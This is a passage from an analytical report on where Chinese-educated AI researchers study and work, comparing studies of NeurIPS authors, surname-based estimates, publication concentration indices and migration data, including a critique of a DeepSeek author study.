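The Economist sampled papers and then listed their authors, which introduces its own bias toward people with many papers. With 600 papers sampled out of 5,823, an author with one paper has about a 10 percent chance of being included, and an author with five has about a 42 percent chance. Prolific authors are often senior researchers who put their names on all their students' work. If a smaller share of them than of their students studied in China, this bias would lower The Economist's figure. MacroPolo also sampled papers, so its design is closer to The Economist's than to Carnegie's.

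Part of the 11-point rise that Ma and Yang report in the Chinese-educated share since 2022 could come from a change in method. MacroPolo searched for every author on randomly chosen papers, whereas Ma and Yang collected complete profiles. They describe their method as the same as MacroPolo's apart from the AI tools and the larger sample, which understates the change. The Economist's 51 percent is only 4 points above MacroPolo's 47 percent for 2022, well within the combined margin of error of about 8 points. The share of authors with Chinese first degrees clearly rose between 2019 and 2022. It probably rose again by 2025, but the difference between the two studies with similar designs, The Economist's and MacroPolo's, is too small to establish that.

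The evidence that more authors now work in China is firmer. The share working there rose between 2022 and 2025 by about 9 points based on The Economist's figure, or about 13 based on Carnegie's. Both studies also found that the American share fell by around 10 points or more.

The size of the change depends on which version of the 2022 results is used. Sheehan and Zhuang give 42 percent for the United States and 28 percent for China. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports Carnegie's figures for the same year as 46.4 and 27.1 percent. Leaving out authors with unknown workplaces would raise both shares in the same proportion, so it cannot fully explain the difference. Ma and Yang may have classified some authors differently, for example by counting people in the Beijing offices of American companies under the United States. The gap between the two countries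 moved in China's favour over three years by about 20 points using the lower American figure, or about 26 using the higher one.

### A tracker that uses MacroPolo's name

MacroPolo Archive's *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, a web page labelled "Version 3.0", says that 11 percent of Chinese-educated researchers work in China and 72 percent work in the United States. But MacroPolo's own figure for China was already 37 percent in 2019, and Carnegie's for 2025 is 69 percent.

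The page is not a continuation of MacroPolo's work. The domain previously carried MacroPolo's closing notice, which said the site would publish nothing new. The present site does not name its owner. MacroPolo Archive's home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, describes the site as an "independent research platform". Yet MacroPolo Archive's *The EU's AI Watermark Mandate Is Here. Now What?* (2026), dated September 2026, more than half a year after MacroPolo closed, credits its original publication to MacroPolo and the Paulson Institute.

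The tracker page's numbers are also inconsistent. According to the page, its data cover every author at three conferences with 9,087 accepted papers, but it counts only 4,622 researchers, about one for every two papers. It lists the share educated in China as 38 percent, while the home page lists 47 percent. The tracker page also lists American institutions as employing 59 percent of top researchers. In MacroPolo's 2019 study, 59 percent of all authors worked in the United States and 11 percent worked in China. Whoever wrote the page seems to have taken the 11 percent and applied it only to Chinese-educated authors.

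*Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States*, a July 2026 policy paper by Myers, repeats the 72 and 59 percent figures. None of the three real studies supports either figure for any year after 2019.

### Authors who work in the United States

The studies also found that in 2019, 31 percent of authors at American universities and companies had earned their first degrees in the United States, 27 percent in China, and 11 percent each in Europe and India. By 2022, 38 percent had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The Paulson Institute says that American-educated and Chinese-educated researchers together made up 75 percent that year, which leaves 37 percent educated in the United States.

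In 2025, by The Economist's count, about 35 percent of US-based authors had Chinese first degrees, as many as had American ones.

In their study for Carnegie, Ma and Yang report that the United States had a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures match the number of authors working in each country minus the number who took their first degrees there, though they sound like counts of people who moved that year. The study has about 3,516 authors in the United States (34.2 percent of 10,280). Subtracting 2,145 leaves 1,371 with American first degrees, or 13 percent of the sample, as Ma and Yang report. Of these, 89 percent, or about 1,220, still work in the United States, where they make up 35 percent of authors.

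That agrees with The Economist. The two sources seem to differ on Chinese first degrees, because Ma and Yang found that the Chinese-educated share of US-based authors had risen by 4 percentage points since 2022. If their 2022 figure was 38 percent, the share is now about 42 percent.

| NeurIPS year | Chinese first degree | American first degree | First degree from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 27% | 31% | 42% |
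| 2022 | 38% | 37% | 25% |
| 2025, The Economist | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| 2025, estimated from Carnegie Endowment figures | 42% | 35% | 23% |

So Chinese-educated researchers are at least as numerous as American-educated ones among the conference's US-based authors. It is uncertain whether their share has grown since 2022, because MacroPolo's sample for that year included only about 400 authors in the United States, which puts the margin of error for this group above 7 points. The growth since 2019 is clearer, and it was matched mostly by a fall in the share of people educated in neither country.

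Ma and Yang also report that in 2025 there were 30 Chinese-educated authors in the United States for every American-educated author in China, down from 46 in 2022. They take this as a sign that the flow has become a little less one-sided. However, the 2022 sample would have contained only about 150 Chinese-educated authors in the United States, and therefore about three American-educated authors in China. One more American-educated author in China would have brought the ratio below 40. The 2025 ratio is more reliable because it comes from a much larger sample, but the comparison with 2022 is weak evidence of a change.

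NeurIPS authors are also a poor guide to the whole staff of an AI company. The Economist found that 15 percent of the people OpenAI credited for GPT-5, released in 2025, had at least one degree from a Chinese university. This is less than half the share among US-based NeurIPS authors, even though the broader definition includes people who went to China only for a master's degree. A product like GPT-5 also needs engineers, managers and safety staff, many of whom never write conference papers. The makeup of research teams within companies can be very different. 凤凰网 mentions a leaked list showing that half of the original members of Meta's Superintelligence Labs came from China, but does not define "came from".

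### Estimates from surnames

Looking up careers is slow, so people who want large samples or long time series often use software that uses names to estimate how many authors are "Chinese".

The simplest programs compare surnames with a list of Chinese surnames, such as Zhang, Wang and Zhao. More advanced ones are trained on a large set of people whose background is known, such as census respondents or Olympic athletes. They calculate how often each surname, given name or sequence of letters occurs in each group, and combine these frequencies into a probability. "Xiaoming Lee" gets a high probability of being Chinese and "Robert Lee" a low one. The user picks a threshold, say 80 percent, and counts everyone above it as Chinese.

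Most of the errors come from writing Asian names in the Latin alphabet. Papers in English rarely include Chinese characters, which would be the best evidence for the software to use. Lee can be Chinese, Korean or English. Lim is common among Koreans and among Singaporeans and Malaysians whose families came from southern China. Yang, Han and Song are common in both China and Korea. Spelling also varies by place. One of the most common Chinese surnames is usually spelled Zhang in mainland China, Chang in Taiwan and Cheung in Hong Kong, and Chang can also be Korean. Software trained mainly on mainland spellings will miss many people from Hong Kong and Taiwan, while software that accepts all spellings will count many Koreans as Chinese.

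The same program can be fairly accurate for one group and useless for another. Suppose it recognises 90 percent of authors with Chinese ancestry and wrongly includes 5 percent of everyone else. If 400 of 1,000 authors have Chinese ancestry, it finds 360 of them and adds 30 others, for a total of 390, which is nearly right. If only 40 do, it finds 36 and adds 48 others. The total of 84 is more than double the true number, and most of the people counted are included by mistake. A surname count is therefore more reliable for a whole conference than for, say, Korean universities, where the program would probably also make more mistakes per person.

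MacroPolo checked 69 NeurIPS 2018 authors with Chinese surnames, which gives an idea of how far a surname count can be off for a whole conference. About 28 percent of all authors had such surnames, and MacroPolo estimated that about 25 percent were born in China. The check's result has a margin of error of about 8 points, which would put the Chinese-born share of all authors between 23 and 27 percent. Given the margins of both studies, this is compatible with the 29 percent that MacroPolo found a year later by tracing first degrees. The check could not find people whom the surname list had missed, such as Uyghurs and Tibetans from China.

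For the conference as a whole, the estimate based on surnames was only a few points too high. The error is probably larger for authors at American institutions, since many Americans have Chinese surnames. Judging by faces is no more reliable. When OpenAI presented its Images 2.0 model in a live broadcast in April 2026, social media users concluded that at least half of the young Asian researchers beside the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, were of Chinese descent. Even if they were right, they could not have learned from the broadcast who had studied in China or who held a Chinese passport.

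Surnames pass from parent to child, so they indicate ancestry and don't change with nationality. China does not recognise dual citizenship, so a Chinese researcher who settles in the United States and becomes a citizen there loses Chinese nationality. A surname classifier would put that researcher in the same group before and after the change of citizenship, along with any children born in the United States.

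## Whether China accounts for the concentration of papers

At NeurIPS, China is the largest single source of papers, and people educated there make up about half of the authors. China explains the concentration of AI papers in both of these senses, but the papers would not be spread more evenly among countries if China produced none. The remaining papers would be slightly more concentrated than the whole is now, because the United States would have half of them.

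### The largest source of papers

The Economist's list for NeurIPS 2025 has 2,152 papers with first authors in China, almost four times the 550 with first authors in the European Union. China's lead over the United States is much smaller and might disappear if Hong Kong were counted separately.

The lead is much larger in AI research as a whole. In *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, Jason Hung uses fractional counting and credits mainland China with 35.9 percent of AI publications in 2025 and the United States with 12.0 percent. The 2025 data are provisional, and only about half of all AI publications list an affiliation. Hung's 2024 figure for China is 33 percent, close to the roughly 29 percent in Stanford HAI's data when papers of unknown origin are excluded.

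### Authors educated in China

The Economist puts the Chinese-educated share of NeurIPS authors in 2025 at 51 percent and the Carnegie Endowment puts it at 57 percent, so "about half" is a fair description.

The share of papers with at least one Chinese-educated author must be higher. The Economist's 600 papers had more than six authors each on average. If teams formed at random, the share of six-author papers with at least one Chinese-educated author would be

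1 − 0.49⁶ = 99 percent.

The real share is lower than it would be if teams formed at random, because people mostly write with colleagues from their own institution. It is probably still well above half.

The domestic share of all authors is the share educated in China multiplied by the proportion of that group working there. The rest of the Chinese-educated share is the diaspora. For 2019, the Chinese-educated share was 29 percent, and Sheehan and Zhuang report that 37 percent of this group worked in China, so domestic researchers made up 0.37 × 29 = 10.7 percent of all authors.

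| NeurIPS year | Study | Chinese-educated share of authors | Of these, working in China | Domestic share of all authors | Diaspora share of all authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | MacroPolo | 29% | 37% | 10.7% | 18.3% |
| 2022 | MacroPolo | 46–47% | 57–58% | 26–27% | 20% |
| 2025 | The Economist | 51% | 68% | 34.7% | 16.3% |
| 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | 57% | 69% | 39.3% | 17.7% |

People working in China account for the whole increase in the Chinese-educated share after 2019, on either set of figures. By The Economist's figures, that share rose by 22 points, as the domestic share rose by 24 and the diaspora share fell by 2. With Carnegie's figures for 2025, the domestic share rose by 29 points and the diaspora share fell by 1.

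The 24-point rise is much too large to be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 6 points if each sampled paper counts as one observation. The fall in the diaspora share has a similar margin, so the true change could easily be zero. If Carnegie's sample has too many young authors, that would affect the size of the rise more than its direction.

Because the conference grew, even a group with a steady share of its authors gained many people. If the number of authors grew about fourfold between 2019 and 2025, as the number of papers did, there were about 13 times as many domestic researchers in 2025 as in 2019, and three to four times as many in the diaspora. Both multiples would be higher if the average number of authors per paper also rose.

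The Chinese diaspora may have become less concentrated in the United States. In 2019, 56 percent of Chinese-educated authors worked there, making up about 16 percent of all authors. By 2025, their share of all authors was about 11 percent based on The Economist's data, or 14 percent based on Carnegie's estimate.

Almost everyone who writes NeurIPS papers in China also studied there. Domestic researchers make up about 94 percent of authors working in China according to The Economist's data, and 97 percent according to Carnegie's. In the United States, about two thirds of authors come from foreign universities.

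### The concentration index with and without China

Excluding two papers with no country, The Economist's list covers 5,761 papers from 47 countries. China has 37.4 percent of them and the United States 31.4 percent. China's squared share is 0.140, the United States' is 0.099, and those of the other 45 countries total only 0.008. Adding these gives a concentration index of about 0.25, the same as if four countries each produced a quarter of the papers.

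China contributes more than half of that sum, but leaving China out would not reduce the sum by that much. The total number of papers would also fall, which would raise every other country's share.

| Papers included | China's share | US share | Share of all others | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 37% | 31% | 31% | 0.25 |
| Without China | – | 50% | 50% | 0.27 |
| Without the United States | 54% | – | 46% | 0.31 |
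| Without either | – | – | 100% | 0.08 |

The papers are concentrated because two countries produce far more of them than any other country. Removing both would lower the concentration index to about what it would be if 13 countries had equal shares. If only one were removed, the other would dominate.

The size of China's share also matters. If China has a share *s* and the other countries on their own have an index of *R*, the index for all countries is

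*s*² + (1 − *s*)²*R*.

Here *R* is 0.27. If the other countries keep their present proportions, leaving China out raises the index as long as China's share, *s*, is below 2*R*/(1 + *R*), or about 43 percent. China's share is not far below that. The index is lowest when *s* is *R*/(1 + *R*), or about 21 percent. China's share is already well above that level, so further growth would make papers more concentrated.

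Counting Hong Kong separately would lower the index but would not change this conclusion. For example, if Hong Kong had 300 of China's papers, the index would be 0.21 with mainland China included and 0.24 with it excluded.

### Before China's rise

In 2019, the United States had 59 percent of NeurIPS authors, which alone contributes 0.35 to the index. The table gives an estimate of the whole index for each year, assuming that authors in all other countries were distributed among those countries in the same proportions as first authors in 2025. For the Carnegie Endowment's figures, the table uses the more exact shares that The Information reported.

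| NeurIPS year | Source of the shares | US share of authors | China's share of authors | Both | Estimated index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Sheehan and Zhuang | 59% | 11% | 70% | 0.37 |
| 2022 | Sheehan and Zhuang | 42% | 28% | 70% | 0.26 |
| 2022 | Carnegie Endowment | 46.4% | 27.1% | 73.5% | 0.29 |
| 2025 | The Economist | 32% | 37% | 69% | 0.25 |
| 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | 34.2% | 40.6% | 74.8% | 0.29 |

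China and the United States together accounted for about 70 to 75 percent of authors throughout. As China rose, authors went from being concentrated in one country to being concentrated in two, which lowered the index. Most of the fall came before 2022, and Carnegie's figures show almost no change since then.

These are shares of all authors, whereas the earlier calculation used first authors, but this makes little difference, since both methods give 0.25 for The Economist's 2025 data. Sampling error is a bigger problem. The American share in 2019 has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the index for that year could be from 0.29 to 0.45. The fall in the index is fairly clear if The Economist's 2025 figure is right, and less certain if Carnegie's is.

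AI research was concentrated long before NeurIPS became so large. *Convergence and Inequality in Research Globalization* (2021) reports that the American share of AI research output fell from 56.9 percent in the 1980s to 20.0 percent in the most recent decade it covers. By its measure of research impact, the American share fell from 70.8 percent to 33.2 percent over the same period.

### All AI publications

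China accounts for most of the concentration in AI research as a whole, because no other country comes close to its share.

| Share of AI publications | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (mainland) | 4.9% | 28.7% | 17.0% | 20.6% | 35.9% |
| United States | 27.6% | 14.9% | 15.6% | 18.5% | 12.0% |
| European Union | 29.5% | 23.0% | 23.2% | 17.3% | 12.4% |
| India | 1.1% | 3.6% | 8.2% | 8.4% | 9.8% |

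Hung calculated the concentration index for each year since 2000. It was lowest in 2016 and highest in 2024 and 2025. He found a statistically significant rise from 2013 onwards, which he attributes mainly to China, but no significant trend over the whole period.

His index isn't comparable with the one for NeurIPS, because it treats the European Union as a single unit while also listing France, Germany and Spain separately, and it leaves out many smaller countries. If each country is counted separately by its share of the world total, the index for 2025 is about 0.16, or about 0.07 without China.

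China is therefore the main reason that AI publications in general are concentrated in a few countries, but not at NeurIPS, where the United States has almost as large a share of the papers.

ICLR 2026 is closer to NeurIPS in this respect. Mainland China and the United States each had about 28 percent of the papers under fractional counting. If the remaining papers were spread among countries as they were at NeurIPS, the index was about 0.17, and leaving out mainland China would raise it to about 0.18.

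### Is it realistic to remove a country?

Deleting China's papers from a list does not show what the list would look like if researchers in China had submitted nothing, partly because a conference has a limited number of places. The organisers could accept other papers instead, and the index would then depend on who wrote them.

| Share of China's 2,152 places that go to the United States | US share of all papers | Concentration index |
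|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 0.14 |
| 31%, its present share of the conference | 43% | 0.21 |
| 43% | 47% | 0.25 |
| 50%, its present share of papers from outside China | 50% | 0.27 |
| All | 69% | 0.48 |

The United States would need to win about 43 percent of the places for papers to stay as concentrated as they are now. This is plausible, because it already has half of the papers from outside China. But many of the best rejected papers might come from smaller countries, which would reduce the concentration.

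The evidence suggests that places are not scarce, contrary to what the objection assumes. The NeurIPS programme chairs wrote in their report on the 2025 review process that they had accepted comfortably fewer main-track papers than the venue could hold, and that space had played a negligible role. A year later the main track was about 50% larger.

The chairs kept the acceptance rate close to that of earlier years. If a conference accepts about a quarter of whatever it receives, losing China's submissions would mainly make the conference smaller. Other countries would gain many places only if papers from China now have a much higher acceptance rate than the rest.

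The calculation removes only papers from institutions in China, so it already allows for a second objection, that Chinese-educated researchers abroad would publish anyway. That is the right test of how much research done in China adds to the concentration. To test how much people educated in China add to it, we would have to remove them everywhere, including from American universities and companies. By The Economist's figures, the United States would then have about 42 percent of the remaining authors, and the index would fall from 0.25 to about 0.20. Chinese-educated researchers do add to the concentration, because many of them work in each of the two countries with the most authors.

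Researchers who now work in China might instead have gone abroad. In 2019, 37 percent of Chinese-educated authors were in China and 56 percent were in the United States. If those shares had held in 2025, China would have had about 21 percent of all authors and the United States about 49 percent, giving an index of 0.30. This assumes that the researchers who went abroad could have found jobs and obtained visas, and would still have written papers good enough for NeurIPS. On those assumptions, the growth of research jobs in China has made the conference less concentrated than it would otherwise have been.

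### Population and graduates

China has about four times as many people as the United States, but it produces far fewer NeurIPS papers per person. The table uses rounded population figures.

| Country | NeurIPS 2025 papers by first author | Population in millions | Papers per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 157 | 6 | 26 |
| Switzerland | 129 | 9 | 14 |
| United States | 1,810 | 342 | 5.3 |
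| South Korea | 244 | 52 | 4.7 |
| Germany | 210 | 84 | 2.5 |
| China | 2,152 | 1,410 | 1.5 |
| France | 103 | 69 | 1.5 |
| India | 28 | 1,460 | 0.02 |

China produces about as many papers per person as France. At the American rate, it would produce about 7,500, more than the whole conference had in 2025. China's large population therefore helps explain how it can lead with a modest rate, but India has slightly more people and only 28 papers. Population also can't explain a rapid change, because China's population barely changed between 2019 and 2025.

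The number of science and engineering graduates is a better explanation. 凤凰网 reports that China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in these subjects in 2020 and the United States about 500,000, a ratio of 3.4 to 1. Among NeurIPS authors in 2025, the ratio of Chinese to American first degrees was a little over 4 to 1 in both studies. China's lead among authors is only slightly larger than its lead among graduates.

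In 2019 the ratio among authors was only about 1.5 to 1. The ratio among graduates would have had to more than double in a few years to account for the change since then, which is unlikely. Graduate numbers can probably explain most of China's current lead as a source of researchers, but something else must explain why so many more of its graduates now reach NeurIPS. Better teaching, more places for doctoral students and stronger incentives to publish are all plausible causes.

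China also has many more AI researchers, with an estimated 51,000 active in the field compared with 14,000 in the United States, according to figures from the data company Digital Science cited by 凤凰网. That is 3.6 times as many researchers, but China has only 1.2 times as many NeurIPS papers, counted by first author. Part of the reason may be that its researchers are younger. The Economist reports that 47 percent of them are students, compared with about 30 percent in the West. Many researchers everywhere also work on subjects that NeurIPS doesn't cover.

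### Growth of the conference

Submissions to the main track of NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. China's share of authors rose because their number grew much faster there than in other countries. If the conference had 100 authors in 2019 and their number rose in line with accepted papers, it would have had about 408 in 2025. The number in China would have risen from 11 to 151, and in the United States from 59 to 131. China would have supplied about 45 percent of the additional authors, and the United States about 23 percent.

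These figures support the view that China gained share by adding researchers rather than by driving American researchers out of the conference. They don't show why China added so many. The conference kept accepting about a quarter of a growing number of submissions, but that only gave new groups room to expand.

### Large institutions and cities

Paper Copilot's list of the eight largest affiliations at NeurIPS 2025 includes six in mainland China: Tsinghua, Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the University of Science and Technology of China, and Zhejiang University. Together they have 3,364 entries, equal to about 28 percent of China's total. The same six are among the eight largest at ICLR 2026, where their entries again equal about 28 percent of China's total.

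China's lead doesn't depend on one or two institutions. Without its five largest, China would still have 9,138 author entries at NeurIPS, compared with 9,058 for all US institutions. Most of China's authors work outside the six institutions.

Praas and colleagues describe Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three hubs that increasingly shape AI research. Having many researchers in one city may help them find collaborators and jobs, and so publish more. But universities and companies also open laboratories where many researchers already work, so clustering could be a result of growth as well as a cause, and we can't separate the two using the counts by institution.

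### State funding

Government and university spending is the most common explanation for China's rise and one of the hardest to test. Hung cites several studies that attribute the rise to state investment and national AI policy, but he doesn't test this himself. He looked for the year in which the trend in each country's share changed most. For China it was 2012, about when deep learning took off and, by his account, when China's national investment in AI intensified.

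That timing is weak evidence that funding had an effect. China's share peaked in 2009 and then fell until 2016, so the break marks the end of its first period of growth. The later rise fits better with the Chinese government's 2017 national AI plan, but companies were also hiring more AI researchers around then. A convincing test would compare universities or fields that received more money with similar ones that received less.

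Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* (2026) argues that the conditions that produce talent matter more than chips or subsidies. Its example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose AI model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, and it says a team educated entirely in China built the model. The Economist claims more narrowly that none of the model's core contributors held a foreign degree. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, traced all 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers and found that over half had never been affiliated with an institution outside China, although some of the others had trained in the United States.

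DeepSeek's staff are good evidence that China can train leading researchers at home, which is consistent with the growing domestic share at NeurIPS. They do little to show that public money was unimportant, because the state pays for much of the university system that trained them.

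## Which researchers stay abroad, return or never leave

Most of the Chinese-educated AI researchers who were in the United States in 2019 were still there in 2025. Over the same six years, the share of Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors working in China almost doubled. These findings concern different people, though commentators cite the first as proof that the United States keeps its talent and the second as proof that it is losing talent. The first finding covers researchers who had already moved abroad by 2019. The growth in China comes mainly from newer researchers, who have decided since then where to study and work.

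### Researchers already in the United States

Sheehan and Zhuang followed up the 100 authors in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had first degrees from Chinese universities and were working or studying at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

About 2.3 percent of the group therefore left the United States each year. Because the sample included only 100 people, the true stay rate could be anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent. Historically, around 90 percent of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate stayed long term, so the result gives no sign of an exodus, but the sample is too small to reveal a modest decline. Sheehan told KrASIA that the American record of keeping these researchers was "honestly quite surprising". Other studies had found a sharp rise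 in the number of Chinese-born scientists leaving the United States for China, across many disciplines.

Of the 87 who stayed, 41 work at American companies, more than half of them at the seven largest technology firms. Another 40 are professors, and six are finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. Among the ten who went to China, five became professors at leading universities, two founded companies and two took senior posts at large technology firms. One of the founders is Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, so even a few departures can have a large effect.

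We can infer little from this group about students who are deciding where to go now. By 2019 all 100 had got visas, found places at American institutions and had a paper accepted at NeurIPS. The sample left out anyone who had failed to get a visa, chosen a doctoral programme in Beijing or gone home before the conference. By 2025 nearly all of the 87 had jobs, which are harder to give up than a university offer. Someone who finishes a first degree in Wuhan in 2026 has no American job to lose and can choose among Chinese employers that did not exist in 2019.

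The group is also too small to explain the growth in China. Suppose NeurIPS 2019 had 100 Chinese-educated authors, 37 in China and 63 abroad, in line with MacroPolo's shares. Given the conference's growth and the shares The Economist found in 2025, there would now be about 720, about 490 of them in China. If one in ten of the original 63 had moved to China, they would account for about six of the roughly 450 additional researchers there. Even if all 63 had moved, they would account for only 14 percent of the increase.

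### Newer researchers

The Economist found that the share of Chinese-educated authors who work in China rose from 37 percent in 2019 to 68 percent in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment puts the 2025 share at 69 percent, below the equivalent rates for the United States (89 percent) and South Korea (77 percent) but above Europe's (60 percent).

These are also stocks, since each covers everyone who wrote a paper for one conference. But NeurIPS grew about fourfold between 2019 and 2025, so even if every 2019 author had published there again in 2025, they would have made up only about a quarter of the total. The 2025 data therefore mostly show where newer authors live.

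More people are also coming back. Among Chinese-educated authors with graduate degrees from abroad, The Economist found that the share working in China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025. We can combine this with the overall shares to estimate how much of the growth came from returnees and how much from people who took all their degrees in China. If everyone in the latter group works in China, and *f* is the fraction of Chinese-educated authors with foreign graduate degrees, then in 2025

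(1 − *f*) + 0.28*f* = 0.68,

which makes *f* about 44 percent. The same calculation for 2019 gives about 72 percent.

| Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All degrees from China, working in China | 28% | 56% |
| Foreign graduate degree, working in China | 9% | 12% |
| Working abroad | 63% | 32% |

On this estimate, people who never went abroad for a degree account for 27 of the 31 percentage points of growth in the share working in China. If the return rate had stayed at 12 percent, that share would still have reached about 61 percent. The estimate is rough because some people with only Chinese degrees work abroad, but allowing for a few of them changes it little. It also counts people who earned their doctorates in China and then worked abroad for a few years as never having left.

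The 28 percent return rate is compatible with the finding that only ten of 100 researchers went to China, because the two figures cover different groups. The 28 percent includes people who went home as soon as they graduated, and people with degrees from Britain, Singapore and elsewhere. Sheehan and Zhuang followed only people who were in the United States on a particular date. If 12 percent of a group are already in China and a tenth of the rest move there over six years, 21 percent of the group will be in China at the end. Newer graduates could account for the remaining seven percentage points.

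### The 89 percent fall in moves to the United States

Stanford HAI's AI Index reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the latest year alone. For every 100 who moved in 2017, about 55 moved in the previous year and 11 in the latest, so about half of the fall happened in a single year.

According to Stanford HAI's description, the accompanying chart shows net flows, meaning arrivals minus departures. The wording, however, suggests that 89 percent fewer people are arriving. Lynch (2026) likewise writes of scholars "moving to the United States" in *Inside the AI Index*, Stanford HAI's summary of the report.

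The AI Index figure shows that the United States gains far fewer researchers from migration than it did, but it does not show whether fewer are coming or more are leaving. The net gain can fall by a much larger percentage than arrivals do. If 1,000 people arrive and 500 leave, the net gain is 500. If arrivals then drop to 800 and departures rise to 745, the net gain is 55, which is 89 percent lower, although arrivals have fallen by only 20 percent. More researchers still enter the country than leave it, as Fortune (2026) points out.

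The data on authors and inventors come from Zeki, which ThePrint (2026) describes as a talent analytics firm that tracks AI researchers and inventors outside China. According to Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain*, an earlier Zeki report found in 2025 that as many top people were now leaving the United States as arriving.

Stanford HAI says the United States has more AI talent than any other country, and Zeki counts 220,520 people there, followed by 50,460 in India. Zeki does not cover China, where Digital Science finds more than three times as many active AI researchers as in the United States. The two companies clearly define a researcher very differently, but a ranking that omits China cannot show that the United States is ahead of it.

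The gap in coverage could also distort the migration figure. If researchers who leave California for Shanghai drop out of Zeki's data without counting as departures, the true net gain is even smaller. Moves in the latest year are harder to detect because researchers often take months to publish from a new address, so the 80 percent fall is the part most likely to change. The figure also combines all nationalities, so it is poor evidence about Chinese researchers in particular.

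The AI Index figure is compatible with the Carnegie Endowment's finding that the share of US-based NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees rose by 4 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, because the number of researchers in a country can grow for years after arrivals begin to fall. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reports that experts warn the effects of recent visa restrictions and research funding cuts may not yet appear in the Carnegie data, because many of these researchers decided to move to America several years ago.

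### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek's papers are the best-known case in the argument about talent. In June 2026, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart published a Hoover Institution study of the company's 356 authors. They found institutional affiliations for 271, of whom 145, or 53.5 percent, had worked and studied only in China. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. Johnston and Zegart conclude that the United States has a retention problem, because American institutions "train researchers who leave".

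The study cannot support that conclusion, because it includes only people who wrote papers for a Chinese company. Suppose 1,000 Chinese-educated researchers move to the United States and 100 later return. Ten of the returnees join one company in Hangzhou, and two of the researchers who stayed in America help write its papers. A study of the company's authors would find that ten of the twelve, or 83 percent, had returned, although the true return rate is 10 percent. A study of OpenAI's Chinese-educated staff would have the opposite bias and find that almost none return.

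The same problem affects the finding that how long researchers stayed in the United States did not predict whether they returned. Only 13 of the authors had spent five years or more there. If long stays make people less likely to return, most of those who stayed would be working for American employers and so would not appear on a DeepSeek paper.

The career histories, which come from OpenAlex, also contain errors. An earlier version of the study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), lists the American institutions where 49 DeepSeek authors had supposedly worked or studied. They include Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre in Houston, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, and Zero to Three, a charity for infants. One member of DeepSeek's core team appears to have worked for Pharmaron, which does research for drug companies.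 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who studied and made his career in Hangzhou, appears as having moved back and forth between China and the United States.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAlex has merged different people with the same name. Augustyn (2026) gives an example in *Significant errors in author information*, a complaint on OpenAlex's user forum. OpenAlex had listed Miaosen Pang as "Marion Pang" and seemed to have combined the record with a biomedical researcher's.

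Merging the records of people who share a name makes researchers look more mobile than they are. If a doctor in Boston shares a name with an engineer in Hangzhou, the merged record can show one person who went to America for a year and came home. Of the 49 authors with American affiliations in the 2025 study, 31 had spent only one year there. Some of those were probably real visits, but false matches would look the same. The true share of DeepSeek authors who never left China may therefore be higher than 53.5 percent.

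Other gaps in the data could skew the share in either direction. OpenAlex takes affiliations from publications, so a researcher who did a master's degree in London but published nothing there would appear never to have left China. In addition, 85 of the 356 authors have no known affiliation. The share would be 65 percent if all of them had always been in China and 41 percent if none had. In the 2025 version, the authors without affiliations had published very little and were probably junior, which makes it more likely that they had always been in China.

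So the study is good evidence that a Chinese company could build a leading model with a team in which about half, perhaps more, had never worked abroad. It is much weaker evidence of how many Chinese researchers return from the United States.

### What "30 to 1" compares

The Carnegie Endowment's study puts the balance between the United States and China at 30 to 1, and press reports disagree on what that ratio means. IANS wrote that for every 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States, only one had made "the reverse move from the United States to China". The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) says that "only one in China made the opposite journey". Readers could easily take either version to mean that one Chinese researcher returns for every 30 who stay.

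The study compares Chinese-educated authors in the United States with American-educated authors in China, so its ratio excludes Chinese-educated returnees.

The underlying numbers fit this reading. If Chinese-educated researchers made up 42 percent of US-based authors in the Carnegie sample, there were about 1,480 of them. A ratio of 30 to 1 then implies about 49 American-educated authors in China. If the estimate above of 12 percent is right for this sample, it contained about 700 returnees, and using them instead would have given a ratio of about 2 to 1. Some of the 700 came back from other countries, so the ratio for returnees from the United States alone would be higher, but probably nowhere near 30 to 1.

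Some of the 49 probably grew up in China, so "Americans in China" is not quite right either. Many Chinese families send their children to American universities for a first degree, and anyone who then went home to work would count as American-educated. The ratio therefore leaves out returnees who went abroad for graduate school but may include a few who left at 18.

The ratio also depends on the sizes of the two groups. The sample has more than four times as many Chinese-educated authors as American-educated ones, so the ratio would be above 4 to 1 even if the same proportion of each group had moved to the other country. About 25 percent of the Chinese-educated authors work in the United States, while 3 to 4 percent of the American-educated authors work in China. Chinese-educated researchers are therefore about seven times as likely to work in the other country, which is still a very large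 difference but smaller than 30 to 1.

The ratio reflects decades of migration rather than movement during 2025, although the Carnegie Endowment presents it as a "balance of talent flows". Some of the Chinese-educated authors in the United States arrived in the 1990s. If all migration between the two countries suddenly stopped, the ratio would barely change for years.

### Reasons for moving

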